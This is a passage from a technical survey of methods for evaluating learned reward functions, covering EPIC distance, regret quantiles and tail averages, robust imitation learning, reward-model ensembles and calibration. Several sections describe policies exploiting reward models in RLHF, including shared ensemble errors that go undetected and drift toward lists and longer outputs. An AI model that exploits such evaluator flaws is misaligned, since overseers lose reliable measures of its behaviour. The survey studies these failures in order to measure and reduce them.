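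Researchers still use EPIC to score learned rewards. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (Koussios, Li and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes models that reward a robot according to how well a camera image matches a written goal. The fine-tuning uses known regularities of the task, for example that a pole leaning left is as bad as one leaning equally far right. It lowered the EPIC distance to the true reward in all four environments. The largest drop was from 0.43 to 0.28 and the smallest from 0.34 to 0.31. Policies also learned faster, which supports the view that the rewards improved. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) trains a reward model to minimise EPIC distance, so the distance on the same data is no longer an independent test.

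*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) uses EPIC for another purpose. It benchmarks methods in which a language model writes reward code and revises it after seeing how a policy trained on that code behaves. Extra rounds of revision brought diminishing returns, probably because later rounds mainly tune coefficients, and the researchers cite an analysis of EPIC distances as further evidence for this.

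The theorem guarantees low regret only when the EPIC distance is small, so a large distance doesn't show that a reward is bad. In Bouncing Balls, for example, the regression reward produced good policies at an EPIC distance of 0.690.

### When the true reward is missing

All of these distances require a reference reward to compare with the learned one, so the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends them for datasets that contain true rewards. Such datasets hardly exist outside benchmarks.

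Gleave and colleagues offer two partial substitutes for measuring distance to the true reward. The first is to build a careful proxy from a large amount of human data and measure distances to that. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so if the proxy is within 0.05 of the true reward and a learned reward is within 0.1 of the proxy, the learned reward is within 0.15 of the true reward. But someone still has to justify the 0.05. The second is to compare rewards from different methods with one another and trust the largest cluster. This fails if the methods share a mistake, for instance because they learned from the same annotators.

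Even a benchmark's reward may not match what people want. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, nine learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward for making a humanoid walk or crawl, but human raters judged all nine unnatural. Two scripted policies scored about as well by hopping backwards and rocking in place. A learned reward at distance zero from the benchmark's reward would also rank these policies highly.

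STARC's guarantees assume finitely many states and actions, although its distances can also be estimated in continuous environments such as Reacher. Gleave and colleagues extend EPIC's bound to continuous spaces by assuming that rewards change smoothly from one state to the next. A reward that drops suddenly at the edge of a cliff violates this assumption, so the bound doesn't cover a case where an evaluator would most want it.

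## Measures between the average and the worst case

Average regret can be low despite a rare disaster, and a single far-fetched reward function can determine a whole ranking based on worst-case regret. Several criteria fall between the two, giving bad cases extra weight while still taking some account of how likely those cases are.

### Quantiles and tail averages

These measures need a distribution of regret. In reward learning it usually comes from the reward posterior: draw a reward function, compute the policy's regret under it, and repeat. The α-quantile is the smallest number that regret stays at or below with probability at least α:

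Quantile_α = min { r : P(Regret ≤ r) ≥ α }

People in finance call this value at risk, or VaR. In the shared example, the 0.6-quantiles of A, B and C are 0, 3 and 5, so A ranks first. The 0.7-quantiles are 4, 3 and 6, so B ranks first.

A quantile of regret does not depend on the size of the regrets above it. In the earlier example, one policy has a regret of 0.1 in every episode and the other has a regret of 1,000 in one episode out of 10,000. Their 0.99-quantiles are 0.1 and 0, so the dangerous policy ranks first, and it still would if its regret in that one episode were a thousand times larger.

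The tail average (conditional value at risk, or CVaR) fixes this by taking the mean regret over the worst fraction q of cases:

CVaR_q = min over t of { t + E[ max(0, Regret − t) ] / q }

Minimizing over t gives the correct tail average even when the cutoff value itself has positive probability, and the (1 − q)-quantile always attains this minimum. Over the worst 1% of episodes, the steady policy has a tail average of 0.1 and the dangerous policy has 10.

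In the shared example, policy A has a regret of 4 in the worst third of cases and none in the rest, so its tail average is (1/3 × 4) / q = 4 / (3q) when q is at least 1/3. Policy B has a regret of 3 in the worst two thirds, so its tail average is 3 for any q up to 2/3. The two averages are equal at q = 4/9. B is better for smaller q and A for larger q.

| Tail average of regret | Worst 1/3 or less | Worst 4/9 | Worst 2/3 | All cases |
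|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.33 |
| Policy B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.33 |
| Policy C | 6 | 5.75 | 5.5 | 3.67 |

If the system may pick its policy at random, it can use the mixture of A and B from the discussion of Wald, which has a regret of 2 under every reward function. The mixture's tail average is therefore 2 for every q, which is lower than the tail average of either A or B when q is below 2/3.

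The risks that a tail average captures depend on the distribution it is taken over. A reward posterior describes uncertainty about what people want, and each regret computed from it is already an average over episodes. A tail average over reward functions therefore won't detect a policy that fails once in 10,000 episodes. An evaluator concerned about such rare failures also has to examine the tail over episodes.

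### Bounds on regret without the true reward

Outside benchmarks nobody can compute a policy's true regret, but a posterior allows a probabilistic bound on it. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, draw N reward functions from the posterior, compute the policy's regret under each, and sort the results. Simply reading off the α-quantile of the sample would ignore sampling error, so they go a little further up the list, to position

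k = αN + 1.645 × √(Nα(1 − α)) − 0.5, rounded up

With 1,000 samples and α = 0.95, that is the 961st-smallest regret instead of the 950th. The true quantile is then no higher than this with about 95% confidence, provided the samples are independent. (Theirs come from a random walk through the space of reward functions, so neighbouring samples resemble each other and the real confidence is probably lower.)

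They tested the bound on 200 random 9 × 9 grids with eight kinds of terrain of unknown cost. For policies from a standard imitation algorithm, the bound on the 0.95-quantile averaged 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine, and it held in 98% of trials. An older bound, which doesn't use how likely each reward function is, gave 142.59 and 47.53. Regret in these grids can't exceed 10 with the reward scale they fixed, so the older bound was useless. It would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94.

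A driving simulation shows why likelihood matters. After one demonstration of safe driving, Brown and Niekum scored three policies with their bound and with a worst-case bound:

| Policy | Collisions | Bound on 0.95-quantile | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives safely, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

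The worst-case bound ranks the safe driver last because it assumes that the person cares only about the feature that differs most from the demonstration. Here that feature is lane use, since the demonstrator used all the lanes. A reward function that depends only on lane use is very unlikely under the posterior, because the demonstrator kept avoiding other cars.

A robot can also use the quantile to decide when to ask for help. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019), the robot computes the 0.95-quantile of regret from each state, asks a person for the right action where it is highest, and updates its posterior. It stops once the quantile is below a chosen threshold everywhere. A common alternative is to ask where the robot is least sure which action is best. In one grid, this led the robot to ask about a state from which it couldn't avoid the blue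 cells anyway, so the answer was of little use. In larger random grids, asking by quantile lowered regret faster than asking by uncertainty. With another method for choosing which behaviour a person should critique, the robot learned more per question, but choosing each one took 866 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds for the quantile method.

### Trading expected return against the tail

Finding the policy with the best quantile is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. The tail average is easier because it is convex, and with known dynamics and finitely many states a linear program can optimise it. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, built a method called BROIL on this. It looks for the policy that maximises

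λ × (average of ψ) + (1 − λ) × (average of ψ over the worst fraction q of reward functions)

where ψ is either the policy's return or its return minus the demonstrator's. Setting λ = 1 gives the familiar policy for the posterior mean, and λ = 0 considers only the tail. With minus the regret as ψ and the worst third as the tail, policy B is best in the shared example when λ is below 1/2, and A is best above it.

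One experiment models a factory machine that ages through four states. Doing nothing is cheap on average but could be very expensive, especially for an old machine. BROIL used 2,000 sampled reward functions and measured tail risk over the worst 1%. With λ = 1 the policy never replaced parts, while with λ = 0 it always replaced them in the oldest state and sometimes in the two states before that. Values in between lowered expected return slightly but greatly improved returns in the worst 1%.

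In another experiment, the robot saw a single demonstration that kept to white cells and avoided red ones, but didn't reveal how bad red was. With λ = 0 and the version of ψ that measures return, the robot took a shortcut through one red cell, since white cells might carry a penalty too and a long detour crosses many of them. With the version that subtracts the demonstrator's return, it avoided red cells altogether.

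The shared example shows the same split between return and regret. C has the best tail average of return when q is below 1/2, B does between 1/2 and 2/3, and A does above 2/3, but C never has the best tail average of regret. Average return and average regret always give the same ranking, but their tail versions can give different rankings, so an evaluator has to say whether a score uses return or regret. Like minimax regret, the tail average of regret is also menu-dependent.

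BROIL beat two older methods on both expected return and tail performance. However, every policy was scored on the posterior that BROIL had optimised for, and the older methods had other objectives. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends BROIL to continuous states and unknown dynamics.

### Sets of priors

An evaluator who doesn't trust a single prior can use a set of them, usually written Γ. The *Gamma-minimax* rule picks the method whose highest Bayes risk over the set is smallest:

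choose m to minimise: max over priors P in Γ of Bayes risk(m; P)

Robbins proposed the Gamma-minimax rule in 1951, according to *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* (2022). If the set of priors, Γ, contains every prior, this is Wald's minimax rule, and if Γ contains only one, the rule minimises Bayes risk for that prior. *Adversarial Meta-Learning of Gamma-Minimax Estimators That Leverage Prior Knowledge* (2020) describes the set with a few inequalities, such as limits on the probability that a quantity lies in a given range.

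Suppose someone specifies only that R3 has a probability between 20% and 60%, and that R1 and R2 share the rest equally. The highest average regret within those limits is 2.4 for policy A, 2.6 for B and 4.4 for C, so A is best. If the upper limit is 70%, A's figure rises to 2.8 and B is best. This method doesn't require an exact prior, and unlike minimax regret it can take into account that R3 is fairly unlikely.

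The tail average, which is the mean regret over the worst fraction q, is a special case. It equals the highest average regret over all priors that give no reward function more than 1/q times its posterior probability. For q = 4/9, R3 can have a probability of at most 9/4 × 1/3 = 3/4, so policy A's highest average regret is 4 × 3/4 = 3, as in the table.

### Weights that shrink with evidence

A set of priors has a sharp cutoff, so it might include a probability of 60% but exclude 61%. Using one can also prevent learning from evidence. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2012) illustrates this with a robot that falls down some stairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes. Either one cupcake is broken, which the client will accept, or ten are. The robot can continue, go back for new cupcakes, or pay to open the box and check. A passer-by reports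 that the first 100 cupcakes are intact, which is much more likely if only one is broken. But updating each hypothesis separately does not help the robot decide, because one hypothesis still implies one broken cupcake and the other still implies ten.

Their solution gives each probability distribution a weight between 0 and 1, and scores an option by its largest *weighted* expected regret. After an observation, it multiplies each weight by the probability its distribution gave that observation, then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1. Here the report has a probability of 0.9 if one cupcake is broken and about 0.35 if ten are, so the weight of the second hypothesis falls to 0.39.

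| Regret | One broken | Ten broken | Largest before the report | Largest weighted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 3,855 |
| Go back | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Check | 4,999 | 4,999 | 4,999 | 4,999 |

The report changes the robot's decision from checking to continuing. If the weights are equal, the rule is Gamma-minimax with regret as the loss. As evidence from a stable source accumulates, the weight concentrates on the distributions closest to that source, and the rule approaches ordinary expected utility.

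The same weights help in the shared example. If R3 has weight w and the others have weight 1, policy A scores 4w and B scores 3, so A is best once w falls below 3/4. Unlike minimax regret, this rule doesn't require anyone to decide whether to remove R3 from the list entirely. Weighting doesn't remove the problem of scale, though, because giving R3 weight w is equivalent to multiplying all its rewards by w. The rule also remains menu-dependent.

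### Ensembles of reward models

Exact posteriors are infeasible to compute for large language models, so researchers often train several reward models and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. Suppose four models score an answer 8 and the fifth scores it 0. The mean is 6.4, the minimum is 0, and the penalised score with λ = 0.5 is 1.28. An answer that all five models score 5 gets 5 under every rule, so it ranks below the first answer by the mean but above it by the two more cautious rules.

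The researchers used a much larger reward model in place of human judgement, and in some runs they flipped 25% of its labels to simulate disagreement between annotators. They then had a language model produce up to 12,500 answers and kept the one with the highest combined score. Compared with single reward models, ensembles improved the final result by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, choosing by the mean eventually made answers worse as the number of samples grew, but choosing by the minimum or the penalised score did not.

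The damage was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced it, but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty (coefficient 0.01) for drifting from the original language model. With a single reward model, preventing the damage required a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably hurt performance.

Taking the minimum score for each answer is stricter than maximin return, because the lowest score can come from a different ensemble member each time. If one member scores two answers 10 and 0 and another scores them 0 and 10, both average 5, but the average of the minimums is 0. The minimum also requires the members' scores to share a zero point. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note in *Helping or Herding?* that adding any constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt leaves its comparisons unchanged, which would make the minimum meaningless.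 They adjusted the training to pull these constants towards zero.

Later work has looked for the principle behind the three rules. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all of them from one formula:

Cautious reward = −β × log E[ exp(−R / β) ]

A very large β gives the mean and a β near zero gives the minimum. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula gives exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. For the scores 8, 8, 8, 8 and 0 with β = 1, it gives 1.61, close to the variance penalty's 1.28 above. With β = 0.5, it gives 0.80, while the variance penalty gives −3.84, lower than any member's score. The penalty is therefore a poor approximation when one member disagrees sharply and β is small. For distributions with heavy tails, Hahami and colleagues suggest a tail average instead. *Provably avoiding over-optimization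 in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the minimum to a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

### Errors that every member shares

None of these rules helps when all the members make the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for such cases in ensembles whose members were pretrained with different random seeds. These ensembles did better than ones whose members differed only in later training. On a summarisation task, the summary picked as the best of several candidates beat the starting model's summary 90% of the time with the more varied ensemble, 87.3% with the less varied one and 85.3% with a single reward model. Taking the minimum score did worse overall than the other ways of combining scores.

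Reinforcement learning still produced flawed outputs that every reward model in the ensemble scored highly. About 8% of the answers in the assistant's preference data were lists, but after training, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, and training for factual accuracy led to summaries that left out numbers. The reward models had learned from the same data and made the same errors when extrapolating, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

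Adding members to the ensemble doesn't solve this. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the true reward from optimising its mean approaches the true reward from optimising the members' expected reward function, because independent errors cancel while any shared bias remains in full. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that a shared error can't be detected from the scores alone. If every member overrates long answers by 2 points, the scores are exactly what they would be if long answers really were 2 points better. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside evidence, such as a check of the answers themselves.

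Afrin and Shihab also estimated that a panel of four models reduced error only about as much as 1.5 independent models would. In a test on school mathematics problems, they used a panel of five to pick the best of 32 answers to each problem. Using the minimum score or a variance penalty picked a correct answer for 13 of 120 problems, and using the plain mean did so for 12. The model generating the answers solved only 3% of problems per attempt, so the test was unlikely to reveal a modest advantage. Still, together with the results of Eisenstein and colleagues, it suggests that the variety of the panel's members matters more than the rule for combining their scores.

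### Choosing and estimating the tail

A common objection to tail averages is that the fraction q is arbitrary. Data can't determine whether to count the worst 5% or the worst 50%, and in the shared example that choice decides between A and B. But the average and the worst case also fix a fraction, though less visibly. An evaluator can report the tail average for many fractions and check which conclusions hold for all of them. C has the highest tail regret at every fraction, so ruling it out doesn't depend on q. The link to sets of priors also gives q a meaning that people can debate, since counting the worst 5% guards against a posterior that understates some probabilities by a factor of up to 20.

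The tail is also hard to estimate from a sample. The worst 1% of BROIL's 2,000 reward functions is only 20 of them. To bound a 0.99-quantile with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs at least 299 independent samples, because with fewer there is more than a 5% chance that none lies beyond it. A 0.9999-quantile requires about 30,000. Drawing more samples from a posterior takes only computing time, but when each sample requires another trained model or a verified answer, getting enough is often impractical. Hahami and colleagues calculate that a variance estimated from five ensemble members has a relative error of about 71%. Afrin and Shihab derived a guarantee against errors that a search can exploit, but with 80 pairs of answers it was too loose to exclude anything, and they estimate that a useful guarantee would require about 100,000 pairs.

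### When the posterior leaves out the true reward

More samples don't help if the posterior is wrong. In the earlier example of someone who picks X out of habit but prefers Y, the method assigns 98% probability to the wrong answer after ten choices. The 0.95-quantile of regret for choosing X is then 0, although the true regret is 1. The tail average over the worst 5% is about 0.36, which at least indicates some risk, but after a hundred choices it is also practically zero.

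Brown and Niekum had this problem in their grid experiments when the demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time. Their method has a setting for the demonstrator's assumed reliability. When it was far too high, at 50, the bound often fell below the true regret. Settings above 1 and up to 10 gave bounds that were highly accurate and still tighter than the worst-case bound. An evaluator who is unsure about the demonstrator can therefore assume more mistakes and accept a looser bound, or compute the bound under several models of the demonstrator and report the highest.

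That works only if the true reward function is among the candidates. A tail average over the worst 5% allows for probabilities up to 20 times higher than the posterior's, but a reward function with zero posterior probability still has zero probability. If people care about noise and no candidate reward function includes it, no quantile or tail average will reflect it, however cautious the settings. Brown and colleagues accordingly say that BROIL doesn't guarantee safety and is robust only with respect to the system's own uncertainty about the reward.

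## Calibration of reward posteriors

Bayes risk, quantiles and tail averages all rely on the probabilities in the reward posterior, so evaluators need to check those probabilities. Forecasters can compare a predicted chance of rain with whether it rained, but if a posterior gives R3 a probability of one third, nobody ever finds out whether R3 was the true reward. Evaluators instead have to test predictions that they can compare with something known.

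### What an evaluator can check

| Prediction | Compared with | Where this is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Which option a person will choose | Choices left out of the training data | Wherever there are human data |
| A credible set: reward functions that together have, say, 90% probability | The true reward | Simulations |
| The return of a policy | Its measured return | Benchmarks, and tasks with measurable results |
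| Whether an answer is correct | An answer key | Mathematics, code and similar tasks |

Calibration is easiest to check against human choices, but this check provides the least information about the reward. Credible sets test the posterior directly, but only for simulated people, whose true reward is known. The evaluator can also observe the true reward in the special case where people want only a correct answer, because the reward is then 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

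### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies:

ECE = Σ (n_q / N) × | q − f_q |, summed over all stated probabilities q

Here n_q of the N predictions equal q, and a fraction f_q of those come true. Exact probabilities rarely repeat in practice, so researchers usually group them into bins, such as 60% to 70%. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives an example. Half of the predictions are 40%, and the event happens in 20% of those cases. The other half are 60%, and the event happens in 80% of those cases. Both gaps are 0.2, so the ECE is 0.2.

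The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. For the 40% predictions it is 0.2 × 0.6² + 0.8 × 0.4² = 0.20, and it is the same for the 60% predictions. Changing the predictions to 20% and 80% would remove the calibration error and lower the Brier score to 0.16. Predicting 50% every time would also be calibrated, since the event happens half the time overall, but the Brier score would be 0.25. The 20% and 80% predictions score better because they are *sharper*, meaning that they are further from the overall rate and so separate likely cases from unlikely ones.

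The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that stating the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty. If an event has probability q and the forecast is p, the expected penalty is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when p equals q. Another proper rule is the log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred.

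### Simulation-based calibration

Simulation-based calibration tests whether a method computes its posterior correctly. The evaluator draws a true reward function from the prior, simulates human data from it using the method's own model of the person, and runs the method on those data. The evaluator then draws samples from the resulting posterior and counts how many put some quantity, such as the reward in one state, below its true value. The evaluator repeats this procedure many times.

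With nine posterior samples, the number that fall below the true value can be anything from 0 to 9. If the posterior is right, these ten counts are equally likely, so the true value lies outside the range of the samples (a count of 0 or 9) in 20% of runs. If the right posterior is a normal distribution and the method reports one with the same mean but half the standard deviation, the true value lies outside that range in about 48% of runs, and the reported 90% intervals contain it only 59% of the time.

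Bajgar and colleagues found a posterior that was too narrow in this way, although they tested only one known reward function and didn't run the full procedure. Their 3 × 3 grid had a goal worth 10 and a dangerous cell worth −30. After 50 demonstration steps, the posterior from their own sampling method was mostly concentrated around the true values. Under the posterior from Chan and van der Schaar's faster method, the true rewards of both the goal and the dangerous cell were extremely unlikely. The faster method uses a single estimate of how good each action is and ties the rewards to that estimate, which removes much of the uncertainty. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the faster method doesn't use the environment's dynamics and the demonstrations never entered the dangerous cell. A version that used the dynamics fixed the problem with that cell.

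In three standard control tasks, policies from both methods came close to expert performance after 15 demonstrations. A badly overconfident posterior can therefore still produce a good policy.

### Why calibration and regret can disagree

A perfectly calibrated reward model can still have regret. Suppose that 70% of a system's answers are correct, and that a reward model gives every answer a 70% probability of being correct. Its ECE is zero, but it can't choose between two answers because it gives both the same score. Picking at random yields a correct answer 70% of the time. If the two answers are right or wrong independently, a perfect judge would pick a correct one 91% of the time, failing only when both are wrong, so the reward model's regret is 0.21 per pair.

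Simeone (2026) points out in the lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* that a forecast is always calibrated if it ignores all the evidence and states the overall rate. Simulation-based calibration has the same weakness. A method that ignores the human data and returns the prior passes the test, because the evaluator drew the true rewards from that prior.

Low regret doesn't require calibration either. Suppose a reward model assigns a 99% probability to one answer being better than another, and it is right in 70% of such cases. The calibration error is 0.29, but a model that assigned 70% would pick the same answer. Hu and Wu's forecasts of 40% and 60% are equally harmless to someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least half, because correcting them to 20% and 80% wouldn't change that person's decisions.

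### When a system can act or ask

The exact probability matters when the system has an option such as asking a person, because whether it should ask depends on how likely it is to be wrong. Suppose a wrong act has a loss of 1, a right act has a loss of 0 and asking has a loss of 0.1. The system should act only if the chance of an error is below 10%. If the model's estimate of that chance is 1% but the true chance is 30%, the system acts, with an expected loss of 0.3. With a calibrated model, it would have asked, with a loss of 0.1.

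The table compares three models on the same cases, in which the proposed act is right 70% of the time overall:

| Stated probability of being right | ECE | Brier score | What the system does | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% in every case | 0.29 | 0.294 | Always acts | 0.300 |
| 70% in every case | 0 | 0.210 | Always asks | 0.100 |
| 95% in half the cases and 45% in the rest, both accurate | 0 | 0.148 | Acts at 95%, asks at 45% | 0.075 |

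Calibration accounts for the drop from 0.300 to 0.100, and sharpness for the drop from 0.100 to 0.075. If the penalty for asking were 0.4, acting would be right even with a 30% chance of error, so stating 99% instead of 70% would do no harm. The overconfidence does harm only when the penalty for asking is between 0.01 and 0.3, where the two stated probabilities lead to different decisions.

A cautious planner also needs credible sets to be calibrated. Simeone proved that if a set contains the true state with probability at least 1 − α, the option with the highest worst-case value over the set achieves at least that value with probability at least 1 − α. In the shared example, R1 and R2 together have a probability of two thirds. Policy A's lowest return under those two is 9, so its return is at least 9 with probability two thirds. (Sets made of R3 and one other reward function guarantee only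 4.) If the posterior is miscalibrated and R3's real probability is 60%, A's return is at least 9 only 40% of the time.

Conformal prediction can build sets with reliable coverage without knowing the underlying probabilities, although the coverage holds on average over cases, not for each one. It needs examples in which the true reward function is known, and these are usually available only in simulation.

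### Guarantees for decision-makers with unknown aims

In the ask-or-act example, the loss from asking is known. Someone who supplies a reward model to many users may not know how much each user loses from different mistakes, but calibration gives all of them a guarantee. As *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) and *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) explain, a user who knows only a calibrated prediction can do no better than to treat it as the true probability. This is because the event happens in 70% of the cases with a stated probability of 70%, so the user's calculation of the loss from each action is correct on average.

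*On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) describes calibration as a guarantee that holds on average across the whole population, so it can fail for groups within that population. A model that is overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones can be calibrated overall and still mislead a user who asks only hard questions.

#### Decision calibration

With many possible outcomes, checking every combination of stated probabilities takes far too much data. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) therefore checks only the errors that could affect a decision. Given a set of loss functions that users might have, a predictor is *decision calibrated* if the average loss computed from its predictions equals the actual average loss, for every loss function in the set and every decision rule that is optimal for some loss function in the set.

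They proved that no user can then reduce their average loss by switching to a rule designed for another loss function in the set, and that every user can correctly predict their own average loss. Predicting loss accurately is closely related to predicting a policy's return, since return is a negative loss. For users who choose among at most K actions, the amount of data needed grows only polynomially with K and the number of outcomes.

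Zhao and colleagues also showed that familiar kinds of calibration are special cases of decision calibration. One of these, confidence calibration, concerns only the probability of the most likely answer. It is equivalent to decision calibration for users who lose 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for "I don't know", as in the ask-or-act example. It gives no guarantee for users who lose more from some mistakes than from others, such as doctors for whom missing a cancer is worse than treating a harmless mole.

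They tested their correction on images of skin lesions, where a hospital has to decide whether to treat. Before the correction, the real loss was generally much greater than the loss computed from the predictions. Afterwards the two nearly matched. The decisions improved only slightly, so most of the benefit was a more accurate estimate of their loss.

#### U-calibration

A good score under one proper scoring rule doesn't give the same protection. In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) give an example in which an event happens half the time, and a forecaster always states 0% or 100% and is right 80% of the time. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 from always stating 50%. A user then bets on each event. Betting that it happens wins 0.9 or loses 0.1, and betting that it doesn't wins 0.1 or loses 0.9. Following the forecasts earns 0.3 per bet on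 average, while always betting that the event happens, as a forecast of 50% recommends, earns 0.4. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that every bounded proper scoring rule has a counterexample of this kind.

They consider all users at once by defining the *U-calibration error* as the largest regret of any user whose payoffs lie between −1 and 1. Regret is the user's shortfall against someone with the same payoffs who relies on a constant forecast of the overall rate. They proved that the average regret is at most four times the ECE, so a calibrated forecaster gives all of these users low average regret.

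The reverse isn't true. Take a forecaster who always says 50%, correctly, and move each forecast towards the actual outcome by a tiny amount that is different every time. The forecasts have become slightly better, but no two are the same, so each is compared with a single outcome and the ECE jumps from 0 to about 0.5. (Grouping forecasts into bins reduces this problem but makes the ECE depend on the bins.)

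A forecaster who always states the overall rate has a U-calibration error of zero, so zero error is a weak requirement, much weaker than zero regret against the best achievable return.

#### Swap regret

Swap regret, a stricter measure, is the amount a user could have gained by consistently replacing each action with another, for instance by asking whenever they had acted. In the ask-or-act example, this replacement gains the user of the 99% model 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 per case, which is the swap regret. Hu and Wu cite a result by Foster and Vohra that predictions are perfectly calibrated exactly when every user who trusts them has no swap regret.

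For imperfect predictions, Hu and Wu define the *calibration decision loss* as the most that any user with payoffs between 0 and 1 could gain from having the stated probabilities corrected. It lies between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE. With an ECE of 0.29, the worst-affected user therefore loses between 0.08 and 0.58 per case to miscalibration.

This measure also detects errors that U-calibration misses. Suppose a model assigns a 25% probability of being right to half of its answers, all of which are wrong, and 75% to the other half, all of which are right. Its U-calibration error is zero because no user would do better with a constant forecast of 50%. But if asking incurs a loss of 0.1 and a wrong act incurs a loss of 1, the system asks every time. With corrected probabilities, it would use the right answers without asking, and its average loss would fall from 0.1 to 0.05.

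#### What the theorems assume

These theorems assume that payoffs are bounded and that users rely on the prediction alone. The bounds scale with the range of payoffs, so a disaster with an enormous loss makes them useless. A measured calibration error applies to new cases only if they come from the same distribution as the test cases. After optimisation shift, an error measured before training may no longer apply.

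In these theorems, the forecaster does not know the user's aims, but the predicted outcome, such as rain, eventually becomes known. The theorems apply directly when the outcome is whether an answer is correct. In reward learning, however, the unknown outcome may be the reward function itself, in which case an evaluator can check calibration only in simulations or in other tasks where somebody knows the true reward.

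### Correct predictions from a wrong reward

Human choices are observable, so we can check how well a method predicts them. But accurate predictions don't show that the method's posterior over rewards is sound, because different reward functions can predict the same choices.

Some ambiguity about the reward is harmless. Potential shaping, for example, changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. Other ambiguities matter more. In Bajgar and colleagues' grid, reaching the goal ends the episode, so a person who heads there may want the goal or may want to escape small penalties everywhere else. The posterior therefore included both positive and mildly negative rewards for the goal. Choices in that grid can't show which explanation is right, but the difference would matter if reaching the goal no longer ended the episode.

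A wrong model of human error can be worse. In the earlier example, someone prefers Y to X by 1 point but picks X 70% of the time out of habit. If a method uses the usual model of noisy choices and learns the size of the preference from the data, it will estimate that X is better by about 0.85 points, because under its model that difference makes people choose X 70% of the time. Its predictions of new choices are then perfectly calibrated, but a system that relies on its posterior still chooses X, with a regret of 1.

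The inferred strength of a preference also depends on the model of human error. A person who picks one clip over another 88% of the time may value it 2 points more, or may value it 1 point more and be twice as sensitive to differences in value. Both explanations predict the same choices, but the preferred clip would still be the better one after a 1.5-point deduction only under the first explanation.

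Simulation-based calibration doesn't reveal wrong assumptions about human error, because the simulated people make the same kinds of errors that the method assumes. An evaluator can instead simulate people who err in other ways, such as from habit or shortsightedness, and check how often the credible sets still contain the true reward. The result depends on which errors the evaluator thought of, but it shows which wrong assumptions the posterior can tolerate.

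### Predicting success on harder problems

Recent evidence on calibration under shift comes mostly from language models that solve mathematics problems, because researchers can check the answers. A *process reward model* scores a partly finished solution by estimating the probability that a language model will reach the correct answer from there. If a correct answer is worth 1 and anything else 0, this estimate is a predicted return. Researchers can test it by having the language model finish the solution many times and comparing the estimate with the fraction of correct answers.

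Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, trained a correction that turns a process reward model's score into a distribution over the probability of success. They fitted it on problems from MATH, a standard collection, and tested it on AIME, a harder competition not used in the fitting. For one leading process reward model, the correction lowered the ECE on AIME from 0.56–0.77 to 0.09–0.42 across solutions from six language models.

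The ECE of 0.09 belongs to a small language model that solves almost none of the AIME problems, so it can be well calibrated just by consistently predicting a low chance of success. For the other five language models, the ECE was still at least 0.30. The correction removed a lot of overconfidence, but a stated probability with an average error of 0.3 is too inaccurate for most decisions about whether to act or ask. Ma and colleagues warn that the method is sensitive to differences between the fitting and test problems.

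They used the probabilities to decide how many solutions to generate. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a 99% chance of at least one success takes

N = log(0.01) / log(1 − p), rounded up

attempts. That is 4 attempts if p is 70% and 44 if p is 10%, so an overconfident model stops far too early on hard problems. With the original scores, the number of attempts was nearly the same whatever the target chance of success. With the corrected ones, it varied much more, and the language models' accuracy generally rose with the number of attempts. The original scores still picked the final answer, so the correction helped only with the decision about how much to try.

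### Separating two sources of overconfidence

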